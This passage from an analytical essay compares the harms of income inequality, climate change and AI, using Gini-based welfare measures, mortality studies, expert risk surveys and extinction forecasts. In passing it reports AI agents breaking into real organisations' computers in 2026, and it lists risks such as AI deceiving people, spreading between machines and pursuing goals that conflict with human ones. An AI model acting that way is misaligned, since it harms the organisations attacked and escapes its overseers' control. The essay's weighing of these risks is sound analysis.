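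Gini = 1 − 2 × 0.2035 = 0.59

The same calculation gives 0.61 for 1980 and 0.52 for 1820. The true values are all higher, because the calculation assumes everyone within each of the three groups has the same income. Still, the change since 1980 is small at most.

Wealth is far more concentrated than income. The richest 10% own three-quarters of it and the poorest half own 2%, which implies a Gini of at least 0.76. Since the 1990s, the wealth of the poorest half has grown by about 3.4% a year, slightly faster than that of the richest 10% as a whole, but billionaires' wealth has grown by about 8% a year. The average person in the poorest half owns $6,500, so 3.4% growth adds only about $220 a year.

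"Rising inequality" therefore means little until the speaker says which data series they mean. Someone who ranks rising income inequality above AI can cite Britain and the United States in the 1980s, or the incomes of the richest 0.1%. Growth in billionaires' wealth is instead evidence about wealth inequality.

### Turning a Gini into lost income

A Gini of 0.40 is a description, and two economists offered ways to turn such descriptions into losses. Amartya Sen's measure of welfare is the mean income multiplied by one minus the Gini:

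welfare = μ × (1 − Gini)

For village A this is 4 × 0.60 = 2.4. If someone repeatedly picks two villagers at random, allowing the same person to come up twice, and writes down the lower of their two incomes, the average will be 2.4. The poorest villager's income is written down in 9 of the 25 possible draws and the richest villager's in only one, so an extra dollar for the poorest counts nine times as much as an extra dollar for the richest.

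If the Gini rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and mean income stays the same, welfare falls from 0.60 to 0.58 of the mean. This has the same effect on welfare as cutting everyone's income by 3.3%. Britain's Gini rose from 0.25 to 0.34, which on its own would cut welfare by 12%, so mean income had to grow by nearly 14% to make up for it.

Anthony Atkinson's method starts from how much good a dollar does for people at different incomes. A common assumption is *logarithmic utility*, which means that doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their wellbeing, so that going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. Atkinson then asked what equal income for everyone would produce the same total wellbeing as the actual incomes. With logarithmic utility, the answer is the geometric mean:

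village A: (1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 10)^(1/5) = 2.99, a loss of 25% of the mean income

village B: (1 × 1 × 4 × 5 × 9)^(1/5) = 2.83, a loss of 29%

Sen's measure gives a loss of 40% for both villages because they have the same Gini. Atkinson's method gives a larger loss for B, where two people rather than one live on an income of 1.

Logarithmic utility is only one setting. Atkinson's general formula has a parameter, ε, for how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer:

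loss = 1 − [average of (xᵢ ÷ μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

At ε = 0 a dollar is worth the same to everyone and inequality costs nothing. Logarithmic utility is the case where ε = 1, for which the geometric mean replaces the formula. The loss grows quickly as ε rises:

| ε | Loss, village A | Loss, village B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 15% |
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
| 2 | 43% | 51% |

Data can help us choose ε, for example by showing how much people will pay to insure against losing income. But the choice is partly ethical, because someone may want to give the worst-off extra weight beyond the fact that an extra dollar helps them more.

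The World Bank's *Prosperity Gap* amounts to choosing ε = 2. Lønborg and Yonzan describe it as the average factor by which people's incomes would have to grow to reach $28 a day. Someone on $14 needs twice as much and someone on $7 needs four times as much, so halving a person's income doubles their contribution to the gap. The gap is about 4.5 worldwide, as it would be if everyone lived on roughly $6.20 a day. According to the World Bank, the gap halved between 1990 and 2013 but has since narrowed by barely 1% a year.

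The choice of method can reverse a ranking. Lønborg and Yonzan give Colombia a mean income of $20 a day and a Gini of 0.54, and Peru a mean of $14 and a Gini of 0.41. Colombia ranks higher on Sen's measure, at $9.20 to Peru's $8.26, but Peru ranks higher on the Prosperity Gap because that measure gives so much weight to the poorest Colombians.

The estimated harm from global inequality depends on the baseline. Compared with a world in which everybody has the same income and the total is unchanged, the World Inequality Lab's income shares for 2025 imply a loss of at least 59% of world income on Sen's measure and at least 53% with logarithmic utility. No policy could achieve that world, since taxes high enough to equalise all incomes would leave people with little reason to earn more. If today's income were shared as it was in 1980, the loss with logarithmic utility would be 58%, so today's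 distribution is worth about 12% more than 1980's.

A more useful baseline is a world in which every country's Gini is 0.05 lower. The Gini in the United States rose by that much in about a decade, and medical researchers commonly report results for a change of this size. In a country with a Gini of 0.40, the gain equals 8.3% of income by Sen's measure.

### Does inequality kill?

People with less money die younger, so an unequal society could have more deaths because more of its people are poor. Kondo also describes a more disputed effect, in which inequality harms everyone's health, including that of the well-off. People may feel stress when they compare themselves with those who are richer, and large income gaps may erode trust. If so, people with the same income would be more likely to die early in a more unequal society.

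*Income inequality, mortality, and self rated health* (Kondo, Sembajwe and colleagues, 2009) looked for this second effect by combining nine studies that had followed nearly 60 million people. The studies had data on both individuals and the places where they lived, so researchers could adjust for differences in personal circumstances. The risk of death was 8% higher (margin of error 6% to 10%) for every additional 0.05 in an area's Gini. The link was stronger where the Gini was above 0.30 and in studies that followed people for more than seven years. It was weaker in analyses that allowed for unmeasured differences between regions, which suggests that other features of those regions explained some of it.

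In his own research in Japan, Kondo tested whether comparison with richer people could be the cause. For each person, his team added up the gaps between that person's income and every higher income in a comparison group, such as people of the same age or occupation, then divided the total by the number of people in the group. In village A, the result is (1 + 2 + 3 + 9) ÷ 5 = 3 for the poorest person and 0 for the richest. The average across all five villagers is 1.6, which equals the mean income times the Gini.

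In a survey of about 47,000 working-age adults, those with larger shortfalls were more likely to report poor health, even after the researchers adjusted for their actual incomes. A second study followed 7,673 people aged 65 or over and found somewhat more disability among those with larger shortfalls. That link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for lifestyle. Kondo reads this as a sign that stress leads people into unhealthy habits. It could also mean that people with unhealthy habits tend to earn less.

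Shimonovich and colleagues repeated the meta-analysis with stricter methods and newer studies. Across 14 studies with 10.7 million people, a 0.05 higher Gini index was associated with a 2% higher risk of death, with a margin of error from 0% to 4%. In England, where about 925 people per 100,000 die each year, a 2% increase would mean about 19 extra deaths per 100,000, compared with 74 under the earlier estimate of 8%. The same difference in the Gini index was associated with 6% higher odds of reporting poor health, which would raise the share of people reporting poor health by about one percentage point from 21.6%.

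They rated the certainty of the evidence on deaths as low and concluded that it was too weak to show that inequality was the cause. Half of the mortality studies had a serious risk of bias, mostly because they may not have adjusted fully for people's own circumstances. The association was stronger in the United States than elsewhere. An earlier review by Lynch and colleagues suggested that gaps in American health insurance could explain such a difference.

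One study came close to an experiment. Between 1987 and 1994, Sweden assigned newly arrived refugees to different municipalities, so chance largely determined how unequal their surroundings were. Refugees in places where the Gini was 0.05 higher had a 4% lower risk of death, but the margin of error ran from 13% lower to 15% higher. The result counts against a large effect but doesn't rule out the 8% increase that Kondo and colleagues found.

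Most of the studies in the newer review may also have measured inequality over too small an area. Ten of the 14 compared cities, districts or neighbourhoods, and none compared whole countries. If people judge themselves against the rest of the nation, their neighbourhood's Gini index is a poor measure of the inequality that affects them. Kondo reports that studies of larger populations were more likely to find a strong link.

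The economist Angus Deaton had already concluded in *Health, Inequality, and Economic Development* (2003) that living in a more unequal place does not itself make people more likely to die, and that the correlations probably come from other factors. He also distrusted much of the data on income inequality.

Even so, sharing income more evenly could still save lives. Deaton began his article by assuming that extra income improves the health of the poor more than that of the rich. If each doubling of income adds five years to a person's life, moving 1 unit of income from the richest person in village A to the poorest doubles the poorest person's income and adds five years to their life. It shortens the richest person's life by about nine months. Average life expectancy rises by about ten months, even though nobody's health depends on anyone else's income. Deaton left open whether redistribution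 works this way in practice.

Only the disputed direct effect should be added to the income losses from Atkinson's method. If logarithmic utility already reflects the food and medicine that a poor person could buy with more money, adding the deaths from poverty would count the same harm twice.

Roughly 60 million people die each year. If the direct effect is real and applies everywhere, lowering the Gini index by 0.05 in every country would prevent about 1.2 million deaths a year using the newer estimate, or 4.4 million using the older one. If Deaton is right, it would prevent none. Most of the evidence comes from North America and Europe, so extending it to the whole world is a guess. The newer estimate is better for a central case, but it should be reduced to account for the substantial chance that the true effect is zero.

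### Why inequality might matter

Some philosophers think inequality is bad in itself. For example, Larry Temkin argues that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. On this view, the gap between a Norwegian and a Malawian is unjust even if the Malawian is healthy and comfortable. Gaps between countries matter a great deal to this argument because nobody chooses where to be born. According to the World Inequality Lab, average income in North America and Oceania is about thirteen times that in sub-Saharan Africa, and education spending per child is about €9,020 compared with €220.

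Derek Parfit raised the *levelling down* objection, which is now standard. If the richest person in village A dropped from 10 to 4, the Gini would fall from 0.40 to 0.23. If inequality is bad in itself, the village would be better in at least one respect, even though nobody in it had gained anything. Temkin accepts this, but replies that fairness can matter even when it benefits nobody, and that an outcome can be better in one respect and worse overall.

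Neither Sen's nor Atkinson's measure treats levelling down as an improvement. In this example, Sen's welfare figure drops from 2.4 to 2.16 because the fall in mean income outweighs the effect of the lower Gini. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to add a separate amount for unfairness, and can't work out from observation how large it should be.

Parfit found more promise in the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. This view calls for a higher ε in Atkinson's formula than the usefulness of money alone would justify. If it raises ε from 1 to 2, the measured loss in village A rises from 25% to 43%.

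Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters is whether people have enough. On his view, a billionaire's income matters only as a possible source of money for people who have too little, and the size of the problem is the number of people below some poverty line. The World Bank estimates that 811 million people live on less than $3 a day and 3.7 billion on less than $8.30. The share below the $3 line has not changed since 2019, and 243 million fewer people would be below it if progress had continued at its 2000 to 2013 pace. Economic growth can reduce these numbers even while the Gini rises, so someone who agrees with Frankfurt should compare AI with poverty rather than with inequality.

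Others object mainly to the power that money gives some people over others. The World Inequality Lab reports that the richest 10% provide most political donations in France and South Korea. If money buys influence over laws and elections, the rising share of wealth held by the very richest matters more than any of the income series, even though it barely changes an income Gini. Nobody has a reliable way to convert this loss of political equality into healthy life years, so a comparison with AI has to list it separately instead of counting it as zero.

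## Estimating the harm from AI

Most of the evidence on climate change and inequality comes from death records and income surveys. AI has caused too little recorded harm to be measured the same way, so estimates of its harm depend on forecasts and on how much one trusts the forecasters.

### Harm so far

The AI Incident Tracker, kept by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers more than 1,400 incidents, anything from a death to an embarrassing mistake, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If every incident had killed one person, which is almost certainly an overestimate, the total for all years would be 1,400 deaths. By the Lancet Countdown's estimate, heat due to climate change kills that many people in a day and a half.

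Incident counts miss harm that nobody reports. If a biased system rejects someone's loan application, they may never learn why. Incident counts also miss harm in wars. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes anonymous comments from the 272 experts in MIT's survey. One expert thought that AI-enhanced drones had caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war in Ukraine. The range is so wide that it is little more than a guess, and casualties include the wounded. Even 100,000 casualties would average fewer than 30,000 a year, less than a tenth of the annual heat deaths due to climate change.

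The gap is narrower when harm is measured in money. Newman and Noy (2023), in *The global costs of extreme weather that are attributable to climate change*, estimated those costs at $143 billion a year from 2000 to 2019. Lost lives account for 63% of that, which leaves about $53 billion of other damage. Another expert in the survey claimed that AI-enabled scams already cost more than $20 billion a year. However, that figure includes many scams that would have happened without AI, while Newman and Noy counted only the damage that climate change had added. The fraud added by AI must be smaller, and it is much harder to measure. Heat also costs about $1 trillion a year in lost work, although some of that would occur without climate change.

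The *International AI Safety Report*, a review by experts from many countries, covers threats ranging from biased algorithms to the loss of control over AI systems, but it can't provide a death toll. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the computers of real organisations. These break-ins matter here mainly as evidence about the forecasts, because much larger cyberattacks are among the harms that experts fear most.

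Anyone who says that AI does less harm than climate change *now* is therefore right, and in deaths the gap is very large.

### The survey of 272 experts

MIT's survey is the most detailed attempt to forecast AI's harm over the next few years. It was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which took place in September, October and November 2025.

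Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 risks over five years. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. For instance, an expert might give 5 points to "negligible", 15 to "minor", 40 to "substantial", 25 to "severe" and 15 to "catastrophic". That answer implies a 15% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of:

0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5 = 3.3 out of 5

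The experts did this twice for each risk, first assuming no new safeguards and then assuming cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the second scenario vague, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no new safeguards are added. With cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for eight of the risks, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper's text gives them. The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from a trade press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*.

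| Risk | No new safeguards | Cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 7% |
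| Inequality and unemployment | At least 11% | 11% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons, hacking computers or spreading from machine to machine. The category covers misuse, accidents and systems that act against their users' wishes. A virus designed with AI would count both here and under weapons, so the rows overlap. MIT Sloan warns against combining them into one figure. If the five risks with intervals were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63%. If they all described the same few disasters, that chance could be as low as 21.5%.

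The confidence intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that each expert may worry most about their own field. The researchers could track invitations to 826 people, 20% of whom completed the survey. Others joined through an open form or professional networks. Some groups were also small. While 120 experts claimed knowledge of dangerous capabilities, only 66 claimed knowledge of inequality and unemployment, and 34 of environmental harm.

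All the experts on the panel also picked their top three concerns from the full list. Only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common pick. There was much more agreement that AI could soon do great harm than there was about how it would do so.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The survey's levels of harm covered ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and democracy, and an outcome could be catastrophic in any of them. The table compares the thresholds for deaths and financial loss, and its last column shows the financial threshold divided by the death threshold.

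| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied value of a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial, upper limit | 99 | $100 million | About $1 million |
| Severe, upper limit | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Catastrophic, lower limit | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

US government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial threshold. A 21.5% chance of a catastrophe could therefore mean an expected loss of as little as $21.5 billion if the experts were thinking of money, or at least $2.15 trillion if they were thinking of deaths.

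The experts' comments suggest that some were thinking of money. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. Another put the threshold at $20 billion a year, evidently by dividing $100 billion over the five years, and concluded that losses from AI scams had already passed it. An expert who reads the scale this way should put the chance of catastrophe close to 100% even if they don't expect a disaster.

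Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold for "catastrophic" losses at $10 billion. They raised it, citing research on cybercrime, because some of the risks were already doing more damage than that each year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion fit no category, because it was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". They also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent across areas of harm. For example, a permanent authoritarian takeover might be as bad as 100 million deaths rather than one million.

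Climate change would easily count as catastrophic on the same scale. The insurer Munich Re put losses from natural disasters in 2024 at $320 billion and attributed 93% of them to weather, which makes $298 billion in a single year. Most of that damage might have happened without climate change, but Newman and Noy's $53 billion a year excludes such damage and still comes to $265 billion over five years. The deaths pass the threshold too:

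369,900 heat deaths a year × 5 years = 1.85 million

An expert who filled in the survey for climate change would therefore have to put nearly all 100 points on "catastrophic", almost five times as many as the AI panel gave to dangerous capabilities. Inequality would also count as catastrophic if its disputed direct effect on health is real. The newer estimate of that effect implies that a difference of only 0.05 in every country's Gini index causes 1.2 million deaths a year.

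This doesn't show that climate change is the larger problem, because the top level has no upper limit. Both 1.85 million deaths and the deaths of all eight billion people count as catastrophic, although the second toll is more than 4,000 times the first. The survey is good evidence that AI specialists expect serious harm within five years, but ranking AI against climate change requires probabilities for much larger losses.

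### Forecasts of extinction

The best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and climate change. They first forecast alone, then debated in teams and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

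The median AI expert in the tournament gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 12% among the AI experts and 2.1% among the superforecasters.

These figures are much lower than MIT's, partly because the two studies defined a catastrophe differently. For a catastrophe by 2030, the tournament's medians were between 0.01% and 0.35%, while MIT's panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The tournament's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, which is 800 times MIT's threshold for deaths. Unlike MIT, the tournament didn't count financial losses. MIT also reported averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, rather than medians.

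*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those contacted responded. Their median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI within a hundred years was 5%, and the average was 14.4%. The question also covers outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future, so multiplying 5% by the world's population would not give the expected number of deaths.

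| Forecasters | Outcome | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | To 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | To 2100 | 12% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |

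The blogger Scott Alexander, who had put extinction from AI at 33%, discussed the tournament's results in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He thought that tournaments of this kind seemed trustworthy, and found it awkward that both groups gave much lower estimates than he and the people he trusted, including Ord. He also asked whether the participants had bad incentives. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the institute based some of its rewards on how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. This encourages careful thought but also rewards staying close to the consensus.

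### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely it is that people's inability to control advanced AI systems will cause extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the same outcome from AI advances of any kind. The second risk includes the first, so it can't actually be smaller. Different researchers answered the two questions, and naming a specific cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

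The survey's questions about progress had a similar problem. The researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, they gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

Estimates of very small probabilities depend even more on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct from any cause by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing the odds of some rare events for comparison, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. People who answer in percentages may write a low number like 1 or 5 when they mean "very unlikely".

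The tournament's figures deserve more weight than the public's because professional forecasters are more used to thinking about small probabilities, and debate gives them a chance to notice inconsistencies. But the difference between 3% and 5% in the table means very little.

### How well the forecasters predicted AI progress

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's short-term questions were known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. Across three standard AI tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. An AI system reached the gold medal standard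 at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had expected in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

Part of the explanation is the timing. The participants gave their final answers by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but this doesn't mean their 3% is the better forecast, because the institute found no clear link between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about extinction. Predicting a test score also takes different skills from predicting whether AI will kill everyone, which depends on how people use the systems, what safeguards they build, and how governments respond.

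More years of results won't settle the matter soon. If the true probability of a disaster is 3%, it will probably not happen, and the forecasters who said 0.38% will look slightly better. To tell the two forecasts apart, one would need about a hundred independent risks of the same kind. If each had a 3% chance of happening, the chance that none of them did would be:

0.97^100 ≈ 5%

If a hundred possible disasters failed to happen, that would be fair evidence for the lower estimate. We can't test estimates of extinction risk from AI this way, because there is only one future with advanced AI.

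### The case for low numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A probability can be estimated from past frequencies, a well-tested theory or someone's judgement. Extinction from AI has no past cases and no agreed theory, so the estimates rest on judgement alone, and nobody has shown that anyone can judge this probability well.

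In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect less danger from AI. They compare it to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in hospitals, power stations and other places where mistakes have serious consequences and regulators demand evidence. A slow spread would give people time to notice and correct failures.

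They also doubt that safety depends on giving AI systems the right goals. A company can limit a system's access and check its work, as it would with an untrustworthy employee, and it can shut the system down. They would rely mainly on defences outside the AI system to guard against misuse. An AI model asked to write a marketing email can't detect whether the sender is a fraudster, but an email provider can block suspicious messages whether or not AI wrote them.

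In reply, Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading much faster than electricity did. People could start using a chatbot at work without waiting for their employer to reorganise. AI companies could also use their own systems to speed up research, so the systems could become far more capable before the rest of the economy adapted.

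Slow adoption of AI by hospitals also does little to delay a criminal, who can use AI to attack a victim that may still be using old software. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses first. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues expected attackers and defenders to reach a rough balance. Attacks would still do great damage, but a prepared society could recover, as it does from earthquakes. This is a plausible argument against extinction from cyberattacks, but it is weaker for engineered viruses, because recovery wouldn't bring back the people they killed.

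AI's progress since the forecasts were made is the strongest evidence against complacency. Another expert in the survey guessed that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and considered that guess conservative. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, for an AI system to complete it half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5 at roughly three hours in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in spring 2026, at 16 hours or more, the longest METR's tests can reliably measure. If that length doubled every four months, it would reach 64 hours in another eight months. Completing such tasks reliably, as the expert forecast, may take somewhat longer than completing them half the time,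 but the forecast now looks likely to come true before 2030.

Faster progress weakens forecasts that relied on slow progress, including some of the superforecasters'. It weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument much less, because they distinguish what a system *can* do from the power people give it. The 2026 break-ins are more directly relevant to that distinction than any test score, because they show that companies don't always keep their agents within bounds. But the break-ins don't show that people couldn't stop a far more capable system.

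In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collected sceptical arguments to rebut them. They argue that people shouldn't ignore a danger because they can't predict it, since they may still be able to prepare for it. They are right about preparation, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who also want societies to become more resilient, would partly agree. But the argument doesn't show how likely harm from AI is, and it applies equally to many other uncertain dangers.

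Debate alone seems unlikely to narrow the range of estimates. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried discuss their disagreements for several weeks. At the end, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 0.1% and the worried group's was about 20%, and neither had changed much. The participants had heard each other's best arguments, so unfamiliarity with those arguments can't explain most of the gap.

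### Which figures to use

Unreliable forecasts could be too low as well as too high, so someone who rejects all of them still needs a reason to put the probability of extinction near zero. Under the earlier cut-off of 1,000 expected deaths a year, extinction from AI could be ignored only if its probability were below one in eight million a year, or about one in 100,000 by 2100. The superforecasters' 0.38% over 78 years is about one in 20,500 a year, nearly 400 times the yearly limit. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to doubt the 3%, but slow adoption and ordinary safeguards don't justify confidence that the probability by 2100 is below one in 100,000.

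The tournament's two medians, 0.38% and 3%, are the best available range for comparing AI with the other problems. Both groups answered the same question about the same period, and unlike the AI Impacts question, it was about deaths. Many informed people give figures outside this range, so it shouldn't be read as a margin of error. A ranking that puts AI first at 3% should be tested again at 0.38%, and then at a tenth of that in case even the superforecasters were too worried.

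## Avoiding double counting when AI affects inequality and the climate

When a company replaces its clerks with an AI system and the clerks end up poorer, their loss could count as harm from AI or from inequality. Someone who measures the two problems separately may count it twice. MIT's expert survey, for example, listed inequality among the risks of AI, while the Gini index measures income inequality regardless of its cause. Likewise, emissions from the data centres that run AI systems could count as harm from AI or from climate change.

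### One rule for shared harms

The solution is to count every harm by its cause or every harm by its outcome, and never to mix the two. By cause, the clerks' loss belongs to AI. By outcome, it belongs to inequality. Suppose the three problems together cost 150 million healthy life years a year, in these invented amounts:

- AI accidents and misuse: 40 million
- Unequal incomes due to AI: 15 million
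- Unequal incomes due to everything else: 45 million
- Warming from AI's emissions: 1 million
- Warming from all other emissions: 49 million

| Millions of healthy life years | By cause | By outcome | Shared harms entered twice | Shared harms left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 40 + 15 + 1 = 56 | 40 | 56 | 40 |
| Income inequality | 45 | 45 + 15 = 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Climate change | 49 | 49 + 1 = 50 | 50 | 49 |
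| Total | 150 | 150 | 166 | 134 |

Grouping harms by cause makes AI the largest of the three problems, while grouping them by outcome makes it the smallest, although the harm is the same. Counting shared harms under both problems overstates the total loss by 16 million healthy life years. This hardly changes the comparison between AI and inequality, because it adds the same 15 million to both, but it moves AI above climate change. Leaving the shared harms out, perhaps to avoid double counting, puts climate change first.

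Counting the same harm under both problems is defensible when comparing the benefits of solving each one alone. Ending AI's harms would save 56 million healthy life years, and ending income inequality would save 60 million. But both figures include the same 15 million, so solving both problems would save 101 million, not 116 million. The figures therefore mislead anyone who adds them up or divides a budget in proportion to them.

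Counting harms by cause suits a government deciding whether to regulate AI, while counting them by outcome suits one deciding how much income to redistribute. For a ranking, it is safest to list the shared harms separately and check whether the order changes when they are counted under one problem instead of the other.

### AI's effect on incomes

AI could change the distribution of income through wages, returns on capital, ownership of AI companies and gaps between countries. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, used survey data on 28,588 British workers to model wages and capital returns. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income had jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile.

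In the model, a new technology lets machines do more tasks in the occupations exposed to it. Workers who lose tasks earn less, but higher productivity raises wages across the economy, and greater demand for capital raises the return on savings and shares. Earlier automation mainly took over routine, lower-paid work, but AI reaches many well-paid jobs, so the wage gap narrows. The wealth gap still widens because well-paid people own the most capital. The table gives the changes in points on the 0 to 100 scale.

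| | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 |

The fall in wage inequality depends on AI replacing well-paid workers. If it mostly makes them more productive, as it might for a lawyer who can take on more cases, their wages hold up better. Low-paid workers then gain less or even lose, and wage inequality may not fall. Wealth inequality rises in either case, so that result is firmer. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo came to a similar conclusion about automation in general, finding that higher returns on wealth increase inequality while incomes at the bottom tend to stagnate.

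These results come from a model in which Rockall and colleagues assumed that AI would spread about as widely as earlier automation had. Their data end in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. The figures can't be used directly in Sen's or Atkinson's measure of harm, which requires the distribution of total income from wages and capital. Because the two changes are in opposite directions, AI's effect on the income Gini could be close to zero.

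Redistribution could be expensive. In a version of the model where firms choose how much AI to adopt, a 15% tax on capital lowers the wage Gini by 3.4 points and the wealth Gini by 3.7, but cuts output by 26.9%. If a country with a Gini of 0.40 lost that share of its income, its Gini would have to fall to 0.18 to keep the same score on Sen's measure, a far larger fall than the tax achieves.

The direction of AI's effect on inequality between countries is clearer. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), another IMF study, estimates that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Better preparation for AI and better access to it in poor countries would narrow the difference but probably not close it.

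### If machines do all the work

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect far more inequality if AI and robots eventually replace all human labour. For now, capital still needs workers. A taxi firm with ten drivers gains little from an eleventh car, so as firms buy more cars, the return on cars falls and drivers' wages rise. With self-driving cars, every extra car could earn money without a driver. If all labour were automated, the owners' share of national income, historically 20–40% in rich countries, would approach 100%.

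Trammell and Patel give a Gini of 0.42 for income in the United States and 0.75 for wealth. A simple calculation shows what happens as the owners' share grows. If the same people are at the top for wages and for wealth, and capital income is as unequal as wealth, the income Gini is a weighted average. With capital earning 30% of income, a wage Gini of 0.28 gives today's figure:

today: 0.7 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.42

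capital's share doubles: 0.4 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.56

full automation: 0 × 0.28 + 1 × 0.75 = 0.75

Trammell and Patel think even 0.75 is too low. The Gini for share ownership is above 0.9, and poorer families hold much of their wealth in houses, which robots would not make more productive. Ordinary savers also can't buy directly into many private AI companies. Trammell and Patel suggest the income Gini might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and go higher if the rich saved more. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import machinery and know-how for an underused workforce.

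All this depends on automation being nearly complete. If some goods still needed human work, people might spend more of their growing incomes on those goods, and workers' share of income could rise. Trammell and Patel accept this. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2023) studied an economy that gets ever closer to automating every task. They found that all income goes to the owners of capital only under a particular condition, so full automation doesn't guarantee the outcome that Trammell and Patel fear.

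Governments could also tax capital and share out the proceeds. Trammell and Patel think this would in one way be easier than it is today, because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work. But owners could build their robot factories in whichever country taxed them least, so the tax would need international agreement.
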